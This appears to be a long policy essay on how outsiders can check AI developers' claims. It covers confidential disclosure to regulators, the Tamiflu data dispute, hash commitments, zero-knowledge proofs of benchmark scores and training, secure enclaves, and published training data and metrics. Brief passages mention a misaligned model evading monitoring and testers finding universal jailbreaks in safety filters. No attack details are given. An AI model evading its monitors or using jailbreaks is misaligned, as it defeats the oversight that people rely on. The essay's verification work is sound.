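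The commercial argument for withholding a detail is strongest when the detail was expensive to discover but is easy to copy. For example, a competitor could copy the percentages in GPT-3's training mix without paying for the experiments behind them. A list of the five sources without the percentages would have been much less useful to a competitor, but would still have shown readers whether the training data included Wikipedia.

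Under European law, information is a trade secret only if it is not generally known, it is valuable because it is secret, and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. Margoni and King doubt that most training data passes this test. Common Crawl, for example, is public, and downloading it does not make it secret. However, the instructions for filtering its pages may well qualify, and so may a private collection such as medical images labelled by specialists.

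Margoni and King think a competitor could only guess at the selection rules from a published list of datasets, because many different filters could produce the same list. But their argument is about what the law protects, and a detail can be useful to competitors even if it doesn't qualify as a trade secret. For example, a company that has just found that a certain dataset improves its model's coding would rather not name it.

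Charnock and colleagues note that reporting how a company divides its computing power could reveal a new training run long before the model comes out. If one company was seen moving more computing power into automating its own research, others might feel forced to do the same. They suggest giving such details to officials and auditors first and publishing them later, or publishing normalised figures. For instance, an index that rises from 100 to 150 would show how fast internal use was growing but not how many chips the company had.

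The danger of misuse justifies a different set of secrets. A precise description of how a company monitors its agents could help an attacker or a misaligned model avoid the monitoring, and a list of prompts that defeat a safeguard could help an attacker get past it. This is a serious reason to withhold parts of a safety report, but it has little to do with most items in the EU's table. Under the form, even national authorities don't get the exact number of parameters or the exact compute. Neither number would enable anyone to make a weapon, so the reason for withholding them must be mainly commercial.

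### Telling officials but not the public

Confidential disclosure is meant to protect both kinds of secret while letting an outsider check the claims. Gauci (2025), in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, argues that companies' worries about reverse engineering and competition apply to publication, but much less to disclosure to a regulator legally bound to secrecy. European courts and competition authorities already examine commercial secrets in confidence. Brundage and colleagues add that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and firms they hire to attack their networks.

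There is some evidence that confidential disclosure works for AI. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British and American governments' AI institutes access to non-public versions of their safety filters. The testers found several weaknesses, including "universal" jailbreaks that work on many kinds of request, and the companies used the results to strengthen the filters. Publishing these jailbreaks while they still worked would have been reckless.

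Lawyers disagree about whether a European company can use trade secrecy to keep information from the regulator as well. Gauci thinks it can, because Article 78 requires officials to show that they strictly need a document, while the company can delay them merely by calling it confidential. Margoni and King argue that the article limits what officials may pass on but does not cancel the company's duty to give them the information. Article 78 also makes an exception where EU trade secrets law permits disclosure. Margoni and King have the better argument on the wording. Gauci's worry is more about practice, since a company with many lawyers can cause long delays even if it would eventually lose.

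Both sides rely on the same February 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which then declined to explain its method. The court held that a company that calls its method a trade secret must still show the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests case by case. The judgment concerned a person's right to data about themselves, so applying it to AI documentation is an argument by analogy.

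The two papers recommend similar remedies. Margoni and King want companies to prove their claims of secrecy and officials to record their reasons so that a court can review them. Gauci would give a company 30 days to justify a claim, after which officials would automatically see the material in a secure setting.

Better procedures would help only if officials could evaluate what they receive. Hatheway writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) that private owners hold nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into industry. Most people able to evaluate leading models work for the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues likewise warn against relying entirely on governments to have the necessary expertise, capacity and speed. Officials can easily check whether the reported parameters, tokens and compute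 are consistent, but they need experts and computing power to judge whether a developer tried hard enough to bring out a dangerous ability.

Officials also depend on the company they supervise. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements, which it expanded in May 2026 to include Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Hatheway notes that CAISI calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government and concentrates on national security. A company that dislikes the results could decline to renew its agreement. European officials can compel disclosure, but the developer writes the documents, and officials may not know what to ask for. METR learned of the training pressure on Claude's reasoning only because it asked Anthropic for details after a reassuring answer.

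A third objection is that when only officials have the evidence, other scientists can't test their judgement, even if the regulator is expert and fully independent. Readers learn that someone examined the claim, but they can't repeat the analysis, try another method or find a mistake. This conflicts with universalism, which requires criteria that anyone can apply. Margoni and King make a related complaint that the EU's public summaries could appear transparent without giving readers enough detail to verify anything.

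### What happened with Tamiflu

Hatheway recommends drug regulation as a model because companies must conduct clinical trials under rules set by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). But a company usually runs or pays for the trials of its own product and then reports to the regulator in confidence. The history of oseltamivir, the influenza drug Roche sells as Tamiflu, shows what can go wrong even with a much stronger regulator than AI has.

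The FDA approved oseltamivir in 1999 and European regulators approved it in 2002. Governments later stockpiled it in case of a pandemic, and Britain alone spent £424 million. They hoped the drug would keep people out of hospital as well as shorten the illness. The main published evidence for this was a 2003 paper by Laurent Kaiser and colleagues, some of them Roche employees, that combined ten of the company's trials. Eight of the ten had never appeared in full in a journal. Among patients with confirmed influenza, 1.7 per cent of those on a placebo went to hospital, compared with 0.7 per cent of those on the drug.

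Cochrane, a network of researchers who review medical evidence, at first accepted the result. In 2009, the Japanese paediatrician Keiji Hayashi pointed out that Cochrane's favourable conclusion about complications depended on Kaiser's paper, and that nobody at Cochrane had seen the eight unpublished trials. When the reviewers asked Roche for the data, it offered access under a confidentiality agreement, which they refused to sign. They later obtained incomplete trial reports from the European Medicines Agency, and Roche released the full reports only in 2013.

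Tom Jefferson and his colleagues at Cochrane published their analysis of the full reports in April 2014. In adults, the drug shortened symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. They found no clear effect on hospital admissions, with an estimated difference of 0.15 percentage points and a 95 per cent interval from 0.9 points fewer to 0.8 points more. The drug caused nausea in about 4 more people in every 100 and vomiting in about 5 more.

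Oseltamivir appeared to prevent one case of pneumonia for every 100 adults treated. The full reports revealed that many of these cases were based on what patients told the trial staff, without an X-ray or other confirmation, which journal readers could not have known. In the trials that used a more detailed form to record pneumonia, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The published figure was correct, but the illness counted was less serious than readers would have assumed.

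Some outside researchers disagreed with Cochrane. In 2015, Joanna Dobson and colleagues, funded indirectly by Roche, analysed individual patients' records from nine trials. They counted only patients with confirmed influenza and again found fewer hospital admissions, 0.6 per cent on oseltamivir against 1.7 per cent on placebo. Jefferson's team had counted everyone treated, partly because a doctor prescribing the drug often doesn't know whether the patient has influenza. The team also suspected that oseltamivir reduces the antibodies used to confirm an infection. If so, infected patients on the drug would be more likely to be left out of the count than those on placebo, and the two groups would no longer be comparable.

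Publication left open whether the drug prevents hospital admissions, but it allowed any statistician to join the dispute, which was now about which patients to count rather than whether to trust Roche.

The FDA, which had the detailed trial data, never let Roche claim in the American labelling that the drug prevents serious complications, but European regulators allowed the company to describe a reduction in respiratory complications. Officials on both sides were competent and had far more evidence than the public, yet they reached different conclusions. For years, outsiders could not find out who had the better reasons. Other American health officials, however, cited Kaiser's paper when they recommended the drug. Confidential disclosure helped the FDA make a more careful decision, but many of the people deciding how much of the drug to buy did not learn the reasons for its caution.

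The episode weakens the argument from regulators' capacity, since the FDA's experts did well, but strengthens the argument from science. It also suggests a way to limit the damage, because the dispute was part of the reason the European Medicines Agency adopted a policy in 2014 of publishing the clinical reports that companies submit with their applications, after removing personal data and genuine commercial secrets.

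Unlike the EU's documents on AI models, a clinical study report is the full record of a finished experiment. It can run to thousands of pages. The EU's documentation form describes how a developer built a model and contains no test results, while the separate Model Report gives the developer's account of its tests. Even if the AI Office published everything it had, outsiders might be unable to redo the analysis as Jefferson's team did, because they would need the prompts, answers and scores.

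Disclosure was also less risky for Roche than it would be for an AI developer. Roche had patents on oseltamivir, so competitors couldn't sell the drug even if they read the full trial reports. AI developers protect many of their methods only by keeping them secret. Trial reports also contain little that could help anyone do harm, and an editor can remove the private medical details. But in a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon, the questions and answers that a reviewer needs to see may themselves be dangerous.

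Delay is a bigger problem for AI than for drugs. Oseltamivir was the same drug in 2014, so a correction five years after the first request was still useful to doctors. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report took only three months, but Anthropic had released a more capable model by then.

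## Proving facts about a model that stays secret

When only a regulator sees a developer's evidence, other scientists have to trust the regulator. Cryptography could let them check some claims themselves without seeing the evidence. The developer publishes a short string or proof that anyone can check on an ordinary computer, and the model never leaves the developer's servers.

### Fixing a file without revealing it

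A commitment fixes the contents of a file without revealing them. The simplest kind is a hash, which can also identify a saved copy of a report. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, "hello" gives a string beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one beginning 185f8db3. The hash is 32 bytes long whether the file holds one word or several terabytes of weights.

OpenAI could have used a hash for its HumanEval forecast, which it said it had registered before GPT-4's training ended. Suppose the forecast was 66 per cent:

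1. OpenAI writes the forecast in a file and adds a long random number.
2. It publishes the file's hash before training ends.
3. After training, it publishes the file. Anyone can compute the hash again and compare.

If the two hashes match, OpenAI wrote down the forecast before it knew the result. To cheat, it would have had to prepare two files with different forecasts and the same hash. Finding two such files would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second. The random number keeps the forecast secret, because without it a competitor could hash all 1,001 forecasts from 0.0 to 100.0 per cent and see which one matched.

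A developer can also commit to a large collection and later reveal a single item. It hashes every document, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash is left, the Merkle root. A billion documents take 30 rounds. To show that a certain document was in the collection, the developer publishes the document along with 30 hashes totaling less than a kilobyte. Anyone can then recompute the root from these.

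A commitment shows only that the file somebody inspects today is the one that existed on the day of the commitment. If the technical report included a hash of the weights, an auditor could confirm years later that the developer had supplied the same model. The hash wouldn't show that the model is good, or that the developer committed to only one model. OpenAI, for example, could have committed to ten forecasts and revealed only the best, so readers would also need a public register of its commitments.

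### Proving a benchmark score

A developer needs a zero-knowledge proof to show what committed weights can do. Such a proof convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to benchmarks. The developer publishes a hash of the weights, runs the model on every test question, and attaches a proof to each answer showing that weights with that hash produced it. Checkers verify the proofs, compare the answers with the answer key and add up the score.

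The proof works because a false calculation is easy to detect once it is written as polynomials. Software turns the model's calculation into equations between whole numbers. Additions and multiplications translate directly, and the software looks up other functions, such as exponentials, in a public table. It then combines the equations into two polynomials that are identical only if every step is correct. Different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so the checker only has to compare them at one random point.

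Suppose a developer claims that

(x + 1)(x + 2) = x² + 4x + 2

when the middle term should be 3x. The two sides agree only at x = 0. At x = 5, for example, the left side is 42 and the right side is 47. A checker who picks x at random from 97 numbers has a 96 in 97 chance of catching the error. Real systems pick from about 10⁷⁶ numbers, so even with polynomials of degree one million, a false claim would survive with a probability of about 1 in 10⁷⁰. The developer has to commit to the polynomials before it learns the random point, and it masks the values it reveals so that the checker learns nothing about the weights.

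On its own, such a proof shows only that the developer has some model that gets the score. A developer could train a special model on the test answers and prove that model's score. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by having the developer commit to the weights before the auditor chooses the questions. The developer then proves the result on those questions. This protects against leaked answers better than any contamination test, provided the auditor's questions are new.

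A model generates text partly at random, so a developer could also run the test a hundred times and prove only the best run. The checkers can prevent this by fixing the random numbers and the number of attempts in advance.

With these precautions, the proof establishes that this model got this score on this test, but not that the test measures danger. A proof of o3's 59 per cent on the virology test would have been valid, but readers would still not have known that a harder version of the test distinguished o3 from o1. South and colleagues write that such a certificate is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". The proof also covers only the calculations that the developer included. If a second model grades the answers, or an agent uses tools, checkers need a proof or a trustworthy record of those steps too. South and colleagues note that even running the code a model writes for HumanEval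 would be much harder to prove than the model's own output.

These systems also require the developer to disclose the model's architecture, which many technical reports leave out. Checkers have to know which equations to expect, so Liang and colleagues' auditor knows the architecture. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, list the same disclosure as a major limitation of their method. OpenAI could not have used either method for GPT-4 without publishing details it had decided to withhold.

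Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' method, ZkAudit, covers training data as well as weights. The developer commits to both, and anyone may then send it a function to compute on them. The developer returns the answer with a proof. For instance, the function could count how many of a benchmark's questions appear in the training data, a figure developers rarely publish.

### What a proof costs

In South and colleagues' tests, the largest language model had only 250,000 parameters. Generating a proof for a single token took 46 minutes and required a key file of 219 gigabytes. A test of 1,000 questions with one-token answers would have taken a month on one machine. Checking each proof took less than three seconds. Two of the eight researchers work at EZKL, which makes the proving software, so they had little reason to exaggerate how slow it is.

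Proving has since become much faster. For GPT-2, *ZKTorch* (2025) reports 599 seconds, compared with 3,601 seconds for an older system on the same hardware, and *zkGPT* reports less than 25 seconds. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) still called such proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. By November, *Sable* (2026) had reported proofs for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters.

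| System | Model | Length of text | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 1 token | 46 minutes |
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama 2, 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | 13 minutes |
| *zkGPT*, 2025 | GPT-2, 124 million | Not stated | 22 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues, 2026 | 13 billion | 512 tokens | 131 seconds |
| *Sable*, 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 1,000 tokens | 15 to 24 seconds |

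The last two rows need qualification. Liang and colleagues timed separate operations on made-up numbers of the right dimensions and added up the times, so their figure is an estimate that covers only those operations. The figure for Sable follows from its reported proving time per parameter and token, which is 40 to 64 times lower than zkLLM's. But Sable ran on a chip with 3.5 times as many processing cores, and its proofs are not zero-knowledge, so they don't guarantee that the weights stay hidden. A system called FlashProve does hide the weights and, according to *Sable*, needs 0.56 trillionths of a second per active parameter and token. If that rate held for a model with 280 billion active parameters, the leaked figure for GPT-4, proving a benchmark run of a million tokens would take about 44 hours.

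Comparing systems by proving time per token can also mislead. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) found that a text eight times as long took only about 1.8 times as much time to prove, so a system tested on short texts looks slower per token than it would on longer ones.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares the published systems and finds that they take roughly 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token to produce a proof, or about six hours to ten days for a million tokens. Only two systems have reported times for the same calculation without a proof, and these suggest that proving makes it between ten and a thousand times slower. A developer that spends $1,000 on running a benchmark might then spend between $10,000 and $1 million on proving the result. A developer could afford that for one important safety test, but hardly for every score in a report.

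Claims about proof systems need checking like any others. When *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* re-ran the public version of zkLLM on a different card, proving 32 layers took 25.5 minutes, nearly twice the time its developers had reported for an entire 13-billion-parameter model. The company Attestable says it can prove 53 tokens per second for Google's Gemma 4 31B on a single chip. But as noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out, the company has not named its proof system or published a security analysis, so outsiders have to take its word.

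### Connecting the score to the model customers use

A developer could prove an excellent safety score for one model and serve customers a different one. Statistical tests can detect some substitutions, but they need a reference copy or earlier samples. To rule out substitution, the developer has to prove that the committed weights also produced the answers customers receive.

*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proposes that the developer publish a Merkle root of the weights and prove each layer separately. Every proof includes a check that the layer's weights belong to that root. A hash of each layer's output links it to the next, so nobody can swap a layer in the middle. Wang measured complete layers only at small sizes and projected the resources needed for GPT-2.

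Proving every answer would be too slow for a chatbot. South and colleagues suggest sending the answer at once and the proof later, or proving only the answers that a customer challenges. Suppose a company secretly uses a cheaper model for 1 per cent of requests, and customers challenge 300 answers at random. The chance that they miss every substitution is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, as long as the cheaper model's answers differ from the real model's. These challenges cannot prove that any particular unchallenged answer came from the real model.

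Others save time by proving only part of each answer. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports proofs of randomly chosen layers for models up to Llama-2-70B, though the result for that model comes from a single run. Checking any layer would expose a company that had replaced the whole model, but checking eight of Llama-2-70B's 80 layers would catch a change to a single layer only 10 per cent of the time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) checks only a path of individual neurons. The developer can commit to the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, whereas a full zkLLM proof for a 7-billion-parameter model took 388 seconds. However, the guarantee is weaker, and the checker sees the weights along the path.

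### Proving what went into training

None of these proofs shows how the developer made the model. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose that the developer give a verifier a training transcript with the data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Repeating the entire run would take as much compute as the original, so they look for ways to detect a false transcript with less.

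The first safeguard makes it hard to invent a transcript afterwards. The developer hashes every item of training data and combines the hashes into a seed, the number that determines the model's random starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer later changes one character of the data, the seed changes, and the data order it produces no longer matches the checkpoints.

The second test uses memorization. A model predicts a passage slightly better just after training on it, and the effect then fades. For each passage, the verifier calculates

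memorization = average loss on unseen text − loss on the passage

In a hypothetical example, if a model's loss is 3.20 on unseen text and 3.12 on the passages it was supposedly trained on last, the difference is 0.08. If the difference is close to zero, the developer probably skipped those passages or made up the checkpoint. Testing 1 per cent of the data this way adds about 1.3 per cent to the cost of training.

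If part of the training looks suspicious, the verifier repeats it and compares the weights. The weights never match exactly, because the chips introduce small random differences, so the verifier has to allow some tolerance.

Choi and colleagues tried these tests on GPT-2 and caught several kinds of forgery, including a transcript that joined two different training runs. Undisclosed extra data was harder to find, and the memorization test missed it because the verifier can't test passages it has never seen. When the team secretly added 5 per cent of computer code to one segment of the training, the weights changed by a suspicious amount, and repeating the segment exposed the addition. Each segment had about 490 million tokens, so the added code came to roughly 25 million. A benchmark of 1,000 questions of 100 tokens each is about 250 times smaller, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that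 their method can miss small additions.

The method can therefore support claims about the broad composition of the training data and the amount of training, but it can't show that no test questions leaked. It gives statistical evidence rather than a cryptographic proof. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which generates its data during training, so it would miss much of what makes recent reasoning models capable.

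The verifier must be able to see the data and weights and have hardware that can repeat parts of the run. Choi and colleagues suggest doing the work on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. For now, the method suits an embedded reviewer better than the public. METR, for example, could not verify Anthropic's figures for training compute, and a transcript would have given it something to test.

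A zero-knowledge proof of training would hide the data from everyone and rule out even small undisclosed additions, because it would cover every step. ZkAudit does this for small models. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues needed up to 328 seconds to prove one training step on one image, although checking the proof took ten milliseconds. They could prove facts about 1,020 flower pictures for $108, or about ten cents per picture. At that price, a billion web pages would cost around $100 million, though text might cost more or less than pictures. A proof also wouldn't show whether anyone had tampered with the data before the developer committed to it.

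The time needed to prove every training step grows with the length of the run. Liang and colleagues cite a system that takes 882 seconds to prove each step for an image model with 10 million parameters. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, which is twelve times as large, in 18,000 steps. Even at the smaller model's rate, proving those steps one after another would take six months. *VeriLoRA* (2025) reports proofs for models with up to 13 billion parameters in 122 to 249 seconds, but it covers only fine-tuning. Developers could use it to show how they adapted a finished model, but the pretraining would remain unproved.

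### Running the audit in secure hardware

With secure hardware, outsiders rely on a chip maker's signature instead of a mathematical proof. An enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so even the machine's owner cannot read or change what runs there. The chip computes a hash of the software loaded in the enclave and signs it with a key designed never to leave the chip. Outsiders can check the signature to learn which program ran.

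*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety audit that runs inside an enclave. The developer sends its encrypted weights to the enclave and the auditor sends the encrypted test, so neither sees the other's secret. The enclave runs the test, releases only the overall score, and signs a statement linking the score to the hashes of the model, the test data and the audit code. A public log stores the statement. When a customer later uses the model, an enclave checks that the weights have the same hash and signs each answer.

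Running the test in an enclave shows which code produced the score on which model. If customers also use an enclave, it shows whether they get the model that the auditor tested. This method suits dangerous or private test questions particularly well, but outsiders who can't see the questions still can't judge whether the test was good.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They compared it with an ordinary CPU and a GPU.

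| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | Graphics chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU score | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave was about 110 times slower than the graphics chip. Nearly all of the slowdown came from using an ordinary processor, and the enclave itself reduced the speed by 10 per cent. By the prices in the table, the enclave cost 48 times as much as the graphics chip. The paper's summary gives a ratio of 21.7, which is for the processor without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on graphics chips with built-in enclaves to cost as little as five times the normal price.

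The graphics chip ran the uncompressed model, which probably explains part of its higher MMLU score. An enclave can certify that one model is a compressed copy of another, but a customer who uses the original would still be relying on the copy's score. This problem is worse for large models, because Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that enclaves did not yet work across several graphics chips, and a model of GPT-4's rumoured size needs about 45 chips.

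Checkers also have to trust the chip maker, in this case Amazon. If Amazon lost its signing key or signed a false statement, outsiders could not tell. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves, so a signature is only as reliable as the chip's latest security fixes. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) therefore recommends zero-knowledge proofs for audits where the checker will trust only cryptography, and enclaves where everyone accepts the hardware.

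A developer could reduce the dependence on one chipmaker by running the same audit on chips from several makers, so that readers could choose which signature to believe. But the developer would have to load the model's weights onto each chip, and a flaw in any of the chips could expose the model.

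## What published information would let anyone check the claims

Developers need proofs and enclaves only for what they refuse to publish. They could publish much of what a checker needs in the technical report or alongside it, where anyone could use it without an invitation or a legal right to see it. The table ranks seven kinds of disclosure by how many new tests each makes possible, from fewest to most.

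| Disclosure | What outsiders can newly test | Main cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and harness | Whether a re-run gives the reported score | Chips to keep old versions running |
| Test prompts, code and scoring rules | Whether the scoring is fair, and whether other wordings change the result | Questions leak into later training data, and a few are dangerous |
| Train-test overlap for each benchmark | How much leaked questions could have raised the score | A search of the training data |
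| Training compute and composition of the data | Whether the figures fit together, and which benchmarks the sources put in doubt | Competitors learn its budget and priorities; copyright owners may sue |
| Weights | How the model behaves without filters, and what happens inside it | Competitors can run the model, and anyone can remove its safeguards |
| Intermediate checkpoints, with the weights | When in training a behaviour appeared | Competitors learn more about the method |
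| Full training data and code, with all of the above | Whether the data explain a result, and whether the training can be repeated | Most of its trade secrets, and the greatest legal risk |

The version, the test materials and the overlap figures are the most useful details to publish for the effort involved, because they take little work to release and concern the scores that readers rely on most. Publishing the test questions spoils them for later models, but a developer can publish a random half, keep the other half private and report the score on each. Outsiders can then re-run the public half. If a later model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, the public ones have probably leaked into its training data. With 500 questions in each half and scores near 80 per cent, a gap of more than about 5 points would be unlikely to occur by chance.

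An overlap percentage or a compute figure is itself a claim that readers may have to take on trust. It is still useful, because it can conflict with other figures. Microsoft published several in October 2026 for its model MAI-Base-2. According to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active, and Microsoft trained it for 38 days on 16,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Each chip can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so at 40 per cent utilisation the run took

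16,000 × (38 × 86,400) × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 5.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At six operations per active parameter per token, this much computing would be enough to train on 110 trillion tokens, several times what developers of open models usually report. The chips probably ran well below 40 per cent of their peak speed, or Microsoft repeated much of its data. Readers can ask which because Microsoft published these figures, but OpenAI has not published enough about GPT-4 for them to raise the equivalent question.

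Publishing a model's weights has the most serious safety consequences of any disclosure because the developer cannot take them back. It also lets outsiders run nearly every behavioural test on a fixed version of the model. To investigate how the model came to behave as it does, they need the training checkpoints and data.

### AlphaFold 3: a description without the code

In May 2024, *Nature* published Google DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts the shapes that proteins form together with other molecules, including drugs. The paper included pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps that a computer cannot run, but not the code itself. Scientists could use the program only through a website that limited the number of predictions per day and the choice of molecules. They therefore couldn't test it on new drug candidates, although its accuracy with drug-like molecules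 was one of the paper's main results.

More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest. *Nature* normally expects authors to make their code available to readers. One signatory, Roland Dunbrack, who had reviewed the paper, said he repeatedly asked for the code and never received it. The journal's editors replied in an editorial that private companies fund most of the world's research and that much of that research never appears in a journal. This is a real argument for flexibility, but the journal seems very unlikely to make the same exception for an unknown laboratory, and an exception that depends on who did the research violates universalism.

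Google DeepMind promised the code for AlphaFold 3 within six months and released it in November 2024, along with weights for academics who applied for them. By then, the Chinese company Baidu and the start-up Chai Discovery had built similar programs. Chai Discovery reported that its program placed drug-like molecules correctly in 77 per cent of cases on a standard test, compared with 76 per cent reported for AlphaFold 3.

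These rebuilt programs made Google DeepMind's figure much more credible, although they could not show how AlphaFold 3 itself performed. Other teams could build them because AlphaFold 3 had three things that GPT-4 lacked: detailed pseudocode, main training data from a public archive of protein structures, and a training run that was small by the standards of language models.

### DeepSeek-R1: what peer reviewers obtained

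DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and submitted a paper on it to *Nature*. Eight reviewers examined the paper, and the journal published it that September along with their comments and DeepSeek's replies. Leading language models very rarely go through peer review.

The published version gives much more detail than the original report about leaked test questions. DeepSeek had searched its training data for 10-grams from the tests and removed the matching texts, about six million in mathematics alone. It acknowledged that this would not catch paraphrases, so scores on benchmarks released before 2024 might be too high. The new version also describes safety tests. DeepSeek rated the model's safety on its own as moderate and reported better results with an additional filter, which anyone who downloads the weights can leave out.

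Another addition was the cost of training. DeepSeek used 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips for 198 hours on a trial version called R1-Zero and 80 hours on R1, plus about 5,000 chip-hours to prepare data:

512 × (198 + 80) + 5,000 ≈ 147,000 chip-hours

At $2 per GPU-hour, 147,000 GPU-hours cost $294,000. News reports often gave that figure as the cost of R1, but the inputs show that it covers only the last stage of training. DeepSeek had already spent nearly $6 million on training the base model.

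The reviewers could get a statement about the training data but no proof. OpenAI had suggested that DeepSeek trained on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek replied that it had not done so intentionally, though the web pages it trained on contained text those models had written. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the reviewers, said nobody could be completely sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to repeat the method suggested DeepSeek hadn't needed OpenAI's output. DeepSeek published only samples of its data and withheld the training code. Within days of R1's release, Hugging Face started a project to rebuild the missing parts.

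### Models with public training data

Outsiders need the training data to answer some questions about a score. In 2022, Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues studied GPT-J, a model trained on a public collection of text called the Pile. They counted how often each number appeared in the text and compared these counts with the model's accuracy on arithmetic problems. On some tasks, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of numbers than for the rarest tenth. A good arithmetic score could therefore largely reflect which numbers the test used. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat this study on GPT-4, because its training data is not public.

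The American institute Ai2 has made it routine to search the training data of its OLMo models. Its program OLMoTrace, released in 2025, searches trillions of tokens of training text for passages that match parts of an OLMo answer word for word. In one example, OLMo solved a competition mathematics problem that required the number of ways to choose 4 items from 10. OLMoTrace found the same calculation, with the answer 210, in the training data. The model may have been able to work it out anyway, but the match makes its correct answer weaker evidence of reasoning.

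Fully open models lag well behind the best closed ones. The largest version of Apertus, from Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. That works out to about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, roughly 1/70 of the estimate for the older Grok-3. When Ai2 released OLMo 3 in November 2025, it claimed only that the model came close to the best open-weights models of the same size, such as a Qwen model from that April.

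Most of this gap comes from funding rather than openness, but publishing the data restricts what a developer can use. The Apertus team removed text from websites that had opted out of AI crawling, including text collected before they opted out. A developer that keeps its data secret is under less pressure to do this.

Even if a developer published everything, not everyone could afford to repeat the full training run. At $2 per H100-hour and 40 per cent utilisation, retraining Apertus would cost about $9 million and retraining Grok-3 about $650 million. If xAI published everything, outsiders without that money could still search the data and use the checkpoints to repeat short stretches of the run.

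### OpenAI's perplexity figures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published measurements of its pretrained models going back to GPT-3.5. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that leading developers usually treat such data as trade secrets. In the essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the figures would help competitors see where the company stood, but he thought shared safety measures were needed urgently enough to justify publishing them.

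The measure is log-perplexity, the same quantity as the loss that OpenAI had predicted for GPT-4. If a model gives the probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N tokens that actually come next in a text, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.4. The log-perplexity is (0.105 + 0.693 + 1.386 + 0.916) / 4 ≈ 0.775. The perplexity is e^0.775, or about 2.2, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens. A perfect prediction would give a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

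A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026), lists all fourteen values from OpenAI's chart. The last column converts them to perplexity on the newspaper's assumption that OpenAI used natural logarithms.

| Date | Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | 2.68 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 | 2.49 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.909 | 2.48 |
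| May 2024 | GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 and 5.1 | 0.893 | 2.44 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 | 2.43 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex and 5.4 | 0.871 | 2.39 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 | 2.33 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 | 2.29 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 | 2.19 |
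| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| November 2026 | Unnamed internal model | 0.732 | 2.08 |

The value fell by 0.025 in the 33 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then by 0.127 in the 11 months between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, about 15 times as fast. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing and only partly to automation, though he says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

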